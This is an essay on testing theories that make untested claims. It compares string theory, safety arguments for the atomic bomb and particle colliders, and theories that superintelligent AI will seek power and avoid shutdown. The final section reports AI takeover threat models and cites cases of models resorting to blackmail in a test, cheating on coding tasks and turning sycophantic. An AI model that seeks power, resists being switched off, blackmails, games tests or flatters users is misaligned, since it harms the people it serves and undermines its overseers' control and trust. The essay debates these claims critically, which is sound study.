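Before 1974, the strongest reason for patience with gravitational waves was that they followed from equations that had already passed other tests. String theory has to reproduce two well-confirmed theories, but neither of them implies strings, so their successes are not evidence that strings exist.

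The confirmed core of a theory supports an untested claim only if the claim follows from that core. The aether case shows that even the people best qualified to judge whether it does can be wrong.

### Agreement on predictions and on what would refute them

By 1990 different groups could calculate how often collisions would produce a Higgs boson of any given mass, and they got much the same answer. But cosmologists who apply the multiverse explanation to Λ get median values ranging from 0.07 to 539 times the observed one, depending on the measure, the prior and the model of star formation.

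Theorists also disagreed for decades about whether general relativity predicted detectable gravitational waves. The waves were real, so the theory could be right without agreement on the derivation. But while theorists disagreed, no observation could have counted decisively against general relativity, because its defenders could have blamed the calculation.

Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg made the clearest advance commitment by saying how small Λ would have to be for their explanation to fail. Astronomers measured a value that was large enough by that standard, but it is too small if the 2024 calculation that produced the median of 539 is right. How defenders of the multiverse respond to that calculation will be better evidence of their commitment than the earlier success was.

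String theorists did worse on this criterion. Ritson (2021), in *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-Empirical Physics*, traces what happened to their expectation that the theory would be unique. In 1985 David Gross hoped the theory would let physicists calculate the constants of nature and perhaps even the number of dimensions of space. After the landscape became a serious possibility in 2003, Susskind argued that uniqueness was a matter of taste and that physicists should stop demanding it. Gross refused, quoting Churchill's "never give up". Nobody had said beforehand that a loss of uniqueness would refute the theory, but the expectation of uniqueness had been one of the main reasons for confidence in it, so those who abandoned that expectation should have become less confident.

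General relativity needed no such pledge, because its supporters could not have lowered the predicted strain to excuse a failed search.

### Pursuit and acceptance

Larry Laudan pointed out in 1977 that deciding how much to believe a theory is separate from deciding whether to work on it. He distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it "as if it were true", from pursuing it, which means developing and investigating it. Scientists may reasonably pursue a theory that is less worthy of belief than its rivals. Otherwise no new theory could get started, since its established rivals have nearly always passed more tests.

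Fischer gives Laudan's example of John Dalton's atomic theory. According to the dominant chemical theory of the time, each element combines more readily with some elements than with others. That theory had a century of support and explained many reactions, while Dalton's faced serious problems. But Dalton's theory implied that elements combine in fixed proportions, which gave chemists much to measure. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, add that the criteria for pursuing a theory are not simply weaker versions of those for accepting it. For instance, an analogy with a well-understood system may be a good reason to develop an idea even if it is a poor reason to believe it.

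Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, attributes much of the dispute over string theory to a failure to distinguish believing a theory from deciding to work on it. He notes that it would be irrational to believe both general relativity and quantum mechanics as they stand, because they contradict each other, but rational to work on both. When Dawid writes that physicists "trust" string theory or find it "viable", he could mean that they believe it or that they think it worth developing. Cabrera finds the same confusion among critics. Woit, for example, moves within a single sentence from whether theorists should give up on string theory to whether they believe it.

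Cabrera therefore recasts Dawid's three arguments as reasons for pursuit. If string theory is the only available way to unify the forces, working on it makes sense even if it is probably wrong. The no-alternatives argument then still holds if a rival or two is discovered, because physicists can pursue several theories at once. A theory that might explain many unconnected facts is worth investigating for that reason alone. Cabrera points out that scientists want more than high probability, which is easy to get by saying very little. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power is almost certainly true, but it contains too little to justify a research programme.

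This removes part of the dispute. Smolin and Rovelli, two of string theory's best-known critics, both say it is worth pursuing. But Cabrera's diagnosis does not fit everyone. By his own account, Dawid told the Munich workshop that the three arguments are reasons to believe. In 2016 the string theorist Joseph Polchinski calculated a probability of 98.5 per cent for string theory, though he added that such calculations were beside the point. These are claims about belief, and people who reject them are not confusing belief with pursuit.

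### The same grades and different verdicts

Ritson's study shows that physicists can agree about a theory's features and still disagree about its promise. In a 2010 lecture, Andrew Strominger gave string theory a report card, with an A for inspiring pure mathematics and a B for inspiring other areas of physics. He predicted that informed people would broadly accept the grades but disagree about whether they amounted to a pass. He added that string theory was the only student in the class, so failing it would mean closing the school.

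Two bloggers on opposite sides of the string wars proved him right in their posts. Luboš Motl, a strong supporter of string theory, agreed with the grades and with the remark about the school. Woit also agreed with the grades, but thought the obvious conclusion was that physicists should try other ideas.

Ritson finds the same pattern in several narrower disputes. Both sides think a theory of quantum gravity must be consistent. John Schwarz, one of string theory's founders, inferred from string theory's consistency that it was almost certainly correct, while Rovelli regards consistency as necessary but not sufficient. Both sides also accept that space and time should not be treated as a fixed background on which strings move, as string theory's usual equations treat them. Smolin calls this fixed background string theory's chief weakness. Polchinski replied that it was a defect of the mathematical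 language, which physicists would eventually replace. When string theory's methods prove useful elsewhere in physics, supporters take this as a sign of progress, whereas Rovelli says it would be strange if so much effort had produced nothing useful.

In each case, people agree on the facts but disagree about what they indicate about future work, so more facts of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter. Ritson also notes that very few critics want research on string theory to stop, so arguing that it should be allowed to continue does little to answer them.

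### How much money and how much confidence

People who agree that a theory deserves work still have to decide how much. Laudan's rule was to pursue whichever line of research is solving problems fastest. Fischer objects that the rate depends on the period chosen. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particle since 2012, which looks like stagnation, but their record over the past century is excellent. Neither record shows what a more powerful collider would find.

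Fischer also discusses a model in which the value of pursuing a research project *R* is

$$PW(R)=EEG(R)-C(R)$$

Here *EEG* is the expected gain in knowledge, which weights each possible outcome by its probability, and *C* is the cost. Suppose confirming either of two theories is worth 100 units and a negative result is worth nothing. A theory that has a 5 per cent chance of being right and costs 1 unit to test scores 4. A theory that has a 50 per cent chance and costs 60 units to test scores −10, so the less credible theory is the better one to pursue. But if success is worth 200 units, the scores are 9 and 40, and the order reverses. As Fischer acknowledges, nobody knows how to express knowledge and money in the same units. The model also leaves out Smolin's actual complaint, which is about how much one more string theorist would contribute compared with one more person working on a rival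 theory.

The Future Circular Collider raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, says that only the funding is unsettled, not the science. King, however, knows of no widely accepted argument that new particles must appear below 100 TeV. The reason to build the machine is therefore to explore, and taxpayers cannot expect a guarantee like the one the no-lose theorem gave the LHC. The philosopher Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can rank such projects. He cites studies in which reviewers' scores had some success in predicting research outcomes within five years, but not beyond. Fischer replies that postponing the choice also does harm, since a generation of physicists without a new collider would have no experiment to train on.

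The expected gain depends partly on how likely the theory is to be right, so questions of belief return here. Even untested theories can be more or less consistent with what physicists already know. Supporters of string theory's rivals therefore went too far when, according to Dawid, they argued in the early 2000s that all theories of quantum gravity were equally speculative without experiments. But Menon points out that an argument may raise a theory's probability by only a negligible amount, and that Dawid has to show that his arguments do more. String theory's failure to meet any of the six criteria is compatible with doing a great deal of work on it, but is much harder to reconcile with giving it a probability of 98.5 per cent.

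## Physics experiments that were feared to be catastrophic

A physicist who trusts the wrong theory of quantum gravity loses time and money. The stakes are higher when the experiment itself could cause the harm, as some people fear of superintelligent AI. Physicists have asked at least twice whether an experiment might destroy the Earth, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders. They could not safely find out by running the experiment, so they had to rely on theory and existing observations of nature.

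### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a group of physicists in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

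The fullest early version of the argument dates from 1946, a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set it out in a secret report, LA-602, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain. Burning can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy:

1. The likeliest dangerous reaction turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). It releases 17.7 MeV, and the three physicists assumed that every fusion released this much.
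2. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. They assumed that every collision energetic enough to overcome the nuclei's electric repulsion led to fusion, and allowed for some fusion at lower energies.
3. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.
4. The ratio of the loss to the gain is the safety factor. If it exceeds 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

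According to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a lay guide to the report, the safety factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls to a minimum of 1.6 at the highest temperatures, about 10 MeV (some 100 billion degrees).

A factor of 1.6 is small, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so they would carry their energy out of any much smaller region. A sphere of that radius contains about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> nitrogen nuclei. Heating the nuclei alone to 10 MeV would take the energy of about 18,000 megatons of TNT, nearly a million times Trinity's 20 kilotons. Since only about 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, Trinity fell short by a factor of about a hundred million. The largest bomb ever exploded, a 50-megaton Soviet device tested in 1961, would have been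 hundreds of times too small even if all its energy had gone into heating the nuclei.

Before Trinity, physicists had Bethe's estimate and further work by Konopinski, but no measurements of nitrogen fusion. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain by then and worried only that the bomb would not go off. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had required extrapolating further from known facts.

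According to a popular story, Compton agreed to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* doubts how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place. Bethe rejected the figure: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

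LA-602 was more cautious. Its last page left open the possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself in the atmosphere" and called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how likely nitrogen nuclei were to fuse. Fusion was less likely than the report had assumed, so the true safety margin was larger.

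### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five or six megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites the test as a case in which experts in a hard science used an inadequate model even though they knew the stakes were high.

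The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly assumed lithium-7 was almost inert, but fast neutrons produce tritium from it too. Ord and colleagues repeat this account, which appears in well-known histories of the bomb and in some of Los Alamos's own documents.

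The usual explanation for the unexpectedly high yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, that its designers overlooked the lithium-7 reaction, is probably wrong. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) confirms that physicists knew little about the reaction in early 1954. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a separate calculation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other weaknesses in the original calculation, perhaps in how it modelled materials under extreme conditions, and think the reason may never be fully understood.

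Bravo is a more worrying example because experts accepted a mistaken explanation for decades and still cannot say what went wrong. If the designers had simply missed one reaction, more careful checking might prevent similar mistakes. The yield was at least two and a half times the prediction, and an error that large in the energy balance for burning air would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6. The case against atmospheric ignition was still secure because the physicists had exaggerated the fusion rate and because no bomb could come close to heating enough air.

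### Strangelets and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash heavy nuclei together. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways in which it might destroy the Earth:

- **Black holes.** A collision creates a tiny black hole, which swallows the matter around it.
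- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its state of lowest energy. A collision tips it into a lower one, and the change spreads at the speed of light.
- **Strangelets.** Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet also contains strange quarks, and might convert any nucleus it touches into more strange matter.

Jaffe and colleagues paid most attention to strangelets, a danger specific to collisions between heavy nuclei. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a disaster would require that strangelets exist, form stable lumps and carry a negative charge, and that RHIC be able to make them. A negative charge would make them attract nuclei, but theory favours a positive one. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that known physical laws "firmly excluded" all three scenarios.

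Part of their case was that nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. When a cosmic-ray proton of energy *E* hits a proton at rest, the energy available to create new particles is about

$$E_{\text{collision}}\approx\sqrt{2Em}$$

where *m* is the proton's mass, 0.94 GeV. To match the LHC's 13.6 TeV, a cosmic ray needs an energy of about 10<sup>8</sup> GeV. Astronomers have recorded cosmic rays with a thousand times as much, which produce collisions about thirty times more energetic than the LHC's. Yet the Moon and the stars are still there.

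Cosmic rays hitting the Earth or the Moon are an imperfect comparison for collider experiments, because whatever they create keeps moving at great speed and might pass through without doing harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave their products almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets they made, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy those stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often this can happen. From this limit, they calculated a risk below 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per year of RHIC operation. They admitted that a suitable assumption could always evade the argument. For example, strange matter might be stable only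 in lumps smaller than the Earth, and a star could contain such a lump without anyone noticing.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Even if they were common, the only observers would be on planets that had been lucky, and they too would see a long history of survival. Tegmark and Bostrom looked instead at when the Earth formed. If disasters had been frequent throughout cosmic history, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. They inferred, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that natural disasters of this kind strike at most once in a billion years. Using the earlier estimates of how collider collisions compare with natural ones, they put the risk from accelerators below 10<sup>−12</sup> a year.

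The correction may itself contain an error. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that if disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for, say, four billion years is the same whenever it formed. A planet's formation date is informative only if the same disasters would also have stopped later planets from forming. That is plausible for vacuum decay, which would leave nowhere for planets to form, but not for a strangelet that consumes a single planet. For strangelets and black holes, the survival of distant stars is better evidence, because humans would exist whether or not those stars had survived.

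Black holes became a more serious question before the LHC opened. Frank Wilczek, who worked on the RHIC review, had given theoretical reasons why existing colliders could not make them, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that later advances in string theory undermined his assumptions. If space has large extra dimensions, gravity could become strong at energies the LHC can reach. Few physicists believed these models described the world, but a safety review had to consider them.

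Ord and colleagues describe how Giddings and Mangano responded in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). The paper has three lines of defence:

1. Several different theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival shows that they are harmless.
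3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These dense stars can stop even fast-moving black holes, and astronomers observe many that are very old.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk, and questions how reliable such an estimate is.

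### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned that question into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can give only the probability of *X* if *A* is true, but anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall probability:

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid\text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 10<sup>−9</sup>. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds 10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999, or just under 10<sup>−9</sup>, to the reader's estimate of the risk. The case where it is flawed adds 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>, or 10<sup>−6</sup>. The total is about 10<sup>−6</sup>, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 per cent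 of it comes from the possible flaw.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 10<sup>−40</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 0 ("impossible") | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |

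On these assumptions, Mangano's 10<sup>−40</sup> and Bethe's "impossible" are no more reassuring than 10<sup>−9</sup>. The last row shows the effect of adding a second, independent argument that also has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, since both would have to fail. Giddings and Mangano's three lines of defence have a similar but smaller effect, because they share some physics and could fail together.

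The formula follows from the rules of probability, so any dispute must be about the numbers put into it. To support a flaw rate of at least one in a thousand, Ord and colleagues use estimates of how many biomedical papers journals would retract if all received equal scrutiny, and note that hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Neither figure measures errors in particle physics, as they partly acknowledge. But Dar and colleagues' argument had about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives about a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

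The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good argument for a number that low and wanted further analysis before the LHC went ahead. Yet a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the flaw in its safety case, and their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

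Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. That reply does not apply to colliders, because physicists had described specific mechanisms by which they might cause a catastrophe.

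### Why some of the arguments were stronger

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller relied on the electric repulsion between nuclei and the radiation from hot electrons, both of which physicists already understood well. Where they lacked data, they chose values that exaggerated the danger. An upper limit on a risk remains valid if its inputs are too pessimistic. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield itself, so either an overestimate or an underestimate would be an error, and they had no comparable margin to protect people from the fallout.

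Well-tested theory and large margins give less reassurance about processes that nobody has thought of, such as the "less simple mode of burning" in LA-602. Stanford's warning about alternatives that scientists fail to conceive applies here too. This makes natural experiments especially valuable. If cosmic rays have produced the same conditions countless times without destroying the stars, that counts against every mechanism by which a collider might cause a disaster, including unknown ones. But the natural collisions must resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters, and physicists only gradually noticed that the speed of the debris matters.

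## Theories of superintelligent agents and the claim that their test lies ahead

Theories about superintelligent agents, hypothetical AI systems that pursue goals far more capably than any human, make two main claims. One is that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility. It will behave as though it gave each outcome *o* a value *U*(*o*) and chose the action *a* with the highest

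$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *P*(*o*|*a*) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome. The usual argument is that any other pattern of choice wastes resources. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and who pays a penny for each swap, will end up with the original drink and three pence less. The other claim is that most goals give an agent reasons to seek power, because money, computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares conclude that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

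Present AI models often follow instructions and show no sign of wanting to take over the world. Defenders of theories of superintelligent agents reply with the deferred-test defence, which holds that present models cannot fairly test these theories because the models are not superintelligent.

### The case for waiting

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are, meant to apply to very capable AI. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as the study of a phenomenon that "hasn't occurred yet". Powerful agents do not exist, and creating one just to observe it would be too dangerous. Altair argues that experiments on existing models would not help either, because those models do not display the phenomenon. Altair thinks researchers already have the information they need, such as the mathematics of computation, but do not yet understand what follows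 from it.

Altair points out that cosmologists worked out the history of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists got the first chain reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try. But both groups had plenty of data. Cosmologists can observe galaxies, supernovae and the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the physicists who built the first bomb had measured many of the reactions it relied on. Even so, the designers of Castle Bravo badly underestimated its yield.

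Altair's comparison with computer science is closer. In 1936 Alan Turing worked out what any computer could and could not do, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one. But Turing had a precise definition of computation, and Altair acknowledges that researchers are still looking for the right mathematical description of an agent. A critic replying to *Agent foundations* says that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, and that many other intuitive ideas have never had one.

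Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, goes further, arguing that current AIs provide nearly no data on the question. The fear of superintelligent AI came from thinking about humans, who can plan in secret and outmanoeuvre less capable rivals. Ruthenis thinks language models can do neither, so their good behaviour shows only that they are a different kind of system. The word "AI" is used for both kinds, but humans are so far the only example of the dangerous kind.

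One critic answers with a story about people who fear an alien invasion. Scientists capture an animal from the aliens' planet, about as clever as a chimpanzee, and tame it easily, which ought to be somewhat reassuring. Ruthenis replies that a tribe might adopt a puppy from a nearby city and wrongly infer from its loyalty that the city's rulers are friendly. The puppy is poor evidence because its loyalty and the rulers' plans have different causes. Today's models would be better evidence than the puppy if developers train their successors in much the same way, but Ruthenis expects they will have to change the method.

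This expectation makes the defence falsifiable. Ruthenis held that the limits that make language models safe would also keep them from ever making outstanding discoveries, such as inventing whole new fields. If an AI built on a language model does make one, Ruthenis could reply that it is no longer a plain language model. But by Ruthenis's own argument, a system that has passed those limits should be of the dangerous kind, so experiments on it would be relevant.

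### Einstein's confidence

Yudkowsky has also argued that a theorist can be justified in feeling certain before the decisive test. In his 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, he recounts that Einstein was asked what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity. Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of candidate theories. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits. A test that a wrong theory passes only one time in a million provides about 20 bits, so it would still leave about a hundred of the 100 million candidates. Since Einstein found the right equations, he must have had enough evidence to single them out. It would be a strange coincidence if he had only just enough, so he probably had good reason to be confident before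 the eclipse.

In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists wrongly think they are right, so Einstein may have been "a lucky draw from the same process". The argument also relies on general relativity being correct, which nobody could take for granted in 1919. A theorist with a wrong theory could use the same reasoning and feel equally sure. In 1936, Einstein was sure enough to submit a paper denying that gravitational waves exist. Nobody yet knows whether a theory of superintelligent agents is correct, so Einstein's example cannot show that its defenders are entitled to his confidence.

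### The charge of unfalsifiability

Nate Showell, who also replied to *Agent foundations*, compares the field to string theory. He argues that both have chosen subjects that experiments can't reach: the Planck scale and the early universe for string theory, and idealised superintelligent systems for the other. Researchers, he says, then use familiar things, such as known particles or existing AIs, mainly as data to fit their theories to.

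Altair answers that the research aims to understand agency in general and eventually make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work, Altair did not yet have a theory to check and would not have been surprised to need several more years. This answer is a good reason to pursue the research, but it is not evidence for Altair's claim that powerful agents are "fatally dangerous by default". Research that has not yet produced a theory cannot support that claim, so the support must come from elsewhere.

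Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome. They argue that because the book makes a claim about what present training methods lead to, its theory should have testable consequences for present systems. They do not demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but if the theory predicts only what future superintelligent AIs will do, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

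The theory is falsifiable in Popper's logical sense, because a superintelligent AI that was built with present methods and harmed no one would contradict it. The complaint is really that the theory has no indirect tests. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing models. For example, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. They think such behavior is to be expected if AIs have "alien drives" that only mostly coincide with being helpful.

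Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are distinctly human. This is a good objection to the word "alien", since a model that learned human motives from human writing might do the same things. It does less to show that such a model would be safe, because a very powerful AI with the motives of a human blackmailer could still do enormous harm.

They also point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone, the behaviour the theory would "most naturally predict". Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train models to sound friendly, so friendly words are weak evidence of what a model wants. Suppose the chance that someone would have caught an AI plotting by now were 80 per cent under their theory and 2 per cent under the rival view. If no one has, the odds on the theory should fall to about a fifth of what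 they were. If the chance under the theory were only 5 per cent, the odds would fall by about 3 per cent. The two sides therefore disagree less about the observation than about what the theory implies for weak systems, and its defenders should have specified that in advance.

The charge is also in tension with itself, because if the theory predicted visible plots, experience has already counted against it and it was not unfalsifiable. To reconcile the two complaints, Barnett and colleagues suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their earlier claims or always made them vague enough to fit anything. Popper said much the same about Marx's followers.

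### What expected utility theory has predicted

In a written debate on 14 September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether very capable AIs would behave as expected utility theory describes. Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped humans to survive on the savanna and yet they went to the Moon.

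Ngo said he wanted successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that these were rare, because people had already made the theory's deep predictions for shallower reasons. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. No other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, he argued, though a critic may dismiss it as common sense. Ngo answered that evolutionary theory had also led to many novel predictions, and that an equally powerful theory of agents should do so too.

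Yudkowsky then predicted in advance that an AI trained until it could solve many novel problems would tend to weigh outcomes by value and possible futures by likelihood, and combine the two to choose between plans. Ngo pointed out that this prediction had not yet succeeded. Yudkowsky turned to everyday examples. People want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops them from making money, they look for a way around it. He said the theory makes the same kind of claims about what we cannot yet check as about what we can.

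Ngo replied, "Any theory can do that." He warned that people easily overestimate how strongly existing data favour an elegant theory, and that advance predictions are the best protection against this. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation, and that a theorist had to reason from them even though the results were already known. Ngo thought the small number of examples made it more troubling that the theory had not successfully predicted anything new about them.

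Yudkowsky was right that old evidence can count. Bayes' rule applies equally to observations made before and after a theory was proposed. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the observation would be if the theory were false. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that want to roll down hills for no reason, and human behaviour is strong evidence against such a world. But a more serious rival to expected utility theory is that people follow habits and rules that work well in familiar situations. If that view gives a 95 per cent chance that people will try to get round a costly regulation, and expected utility theory gives 99 per cent, the likelihood ratio is only 1.04. The two views differ mainly about unfamiliar situations and much more capable minds, where everyday examples provide little evidence.

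In later discussion Ngo said that expected utility theory is well defined only in limited, artificial settings, and that elsewhere it may be no more than an evocative metaphor. He compared this to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money "flows". Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was holding a mathematical idea to the standard of an empirical theory, and noted that nobody judges probability theory by whether it has led to the discovery of a new planet. He thought the right question was how we know that a real system resembles the abstraction. This correction is fair, but the fear of superintelligent AI still needs evidence, because it depends on the claim that real AIs will resemble the abstraction.

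Yudkowsky also said that he was less confident than he would be about thermodynamics, and compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has to guess which way is north without a tested theory of forests. Guessing like this is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but it offers much less support for a prediction that everyone will die.

### Wentworth's prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, responded to the debate with the kind of prediction that Ngo had wanted. Bacteria need several resources, such as energy, amino acids and fats for their membranes, and can often convert one into another:

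1. A bacterium that turned substance A into B and then back into A would burn energy for nothing, so it should suppress one of the two reactions.
2. Utility theory extends this to the whole network of reactions. At any given time, it should be possible to assign a value to each substance so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.
3. If a cell also stores resources, such as fat, their value should be a weighted average of their values in the environments it might face later, with consistent weights.

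Wentworth had not seen any data on whether this holds. He expected exceptions where a cell burns energy for a purpose the model leaves out, such as responding quickly to a change. But he said that if biologists examined an exception and found no such purpose, it would be "a very big strike" against the theory.

Even so, a successful prediction would provide little evidence about AI. Biologists already expect natural selection to favour cells that do not waste resources, so the result would not clearly favour utility theory over that explanation. A bacterium can also use resources efficiently without making plans or seeking power. The example shows that the theory can have testable consequences, but the disputed claims about superintelligent agents could be false even if every bacterium behaved as the theory predicts.

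### Whether both sides are equally untestable

Some defenders consider the charge of unfalsifiability one-sided. One argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If the view that AI will kill everyone makes the same predictions about the next few years as the view that it will not, evidence from those years cannot refute either view, and it is unfair to call only the first unfalsifiable.

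A critic replied by comparing this to the claim that Jesus will come again. If he comes tomorrow, that refutes those who said he never would, but if he doesn't, believers can go on waiting. Popper found the same asymmetry in bare claims of existence. The defender answered that a believer who gives the event some chance each day should become slightly less confident each day it doesn't happen.

The critic found the same asymmetry in an essay MIRI published in 2007. He read the essay as implying that an AI could make money and be charismatic. He thought these predictions had aged well, but that an uncharismatic AI in 2025 would not have refuted them, because they had no date.

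The defender is right that an observation both views predict equally well cannot favour either. But this does not make every level of confidence reasonable. If the evidence favours neither view, a person's confidence depends mostly on what they thought before, and anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 80 per cent or below 1 per cent should explain where that figure came from.

### The six criteria applied to AI

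The criteria drawn from the physics cases give a mixed result. The grades below are as open to dispute as the earlier ones.

| Criterion | Superintelligent agents | String theory |
|---|---|---|
| Location | No | No |
| Interim checks | Partly | No |
| Confirmed core | Partly | No |
| Agreed derivation | No | No |
| Commitment | No | No |
| Approach | Yes | No |

AI has no equivalent of the no-lose theorem for the Higgs boson. Nobody has proved how capable an AI must be before it starts to seek power, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that capability. Whenever a new model turns out to be harmless, a defender of the theory can say that the dangerous level is higher. The best reply is Ruthenis's, that an AI with the general abilities of a human genius would probably be capable enough. That roughly locates the test, but people who disagree about whether current systems have reached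 this level will also disagree about whether the test has begun.

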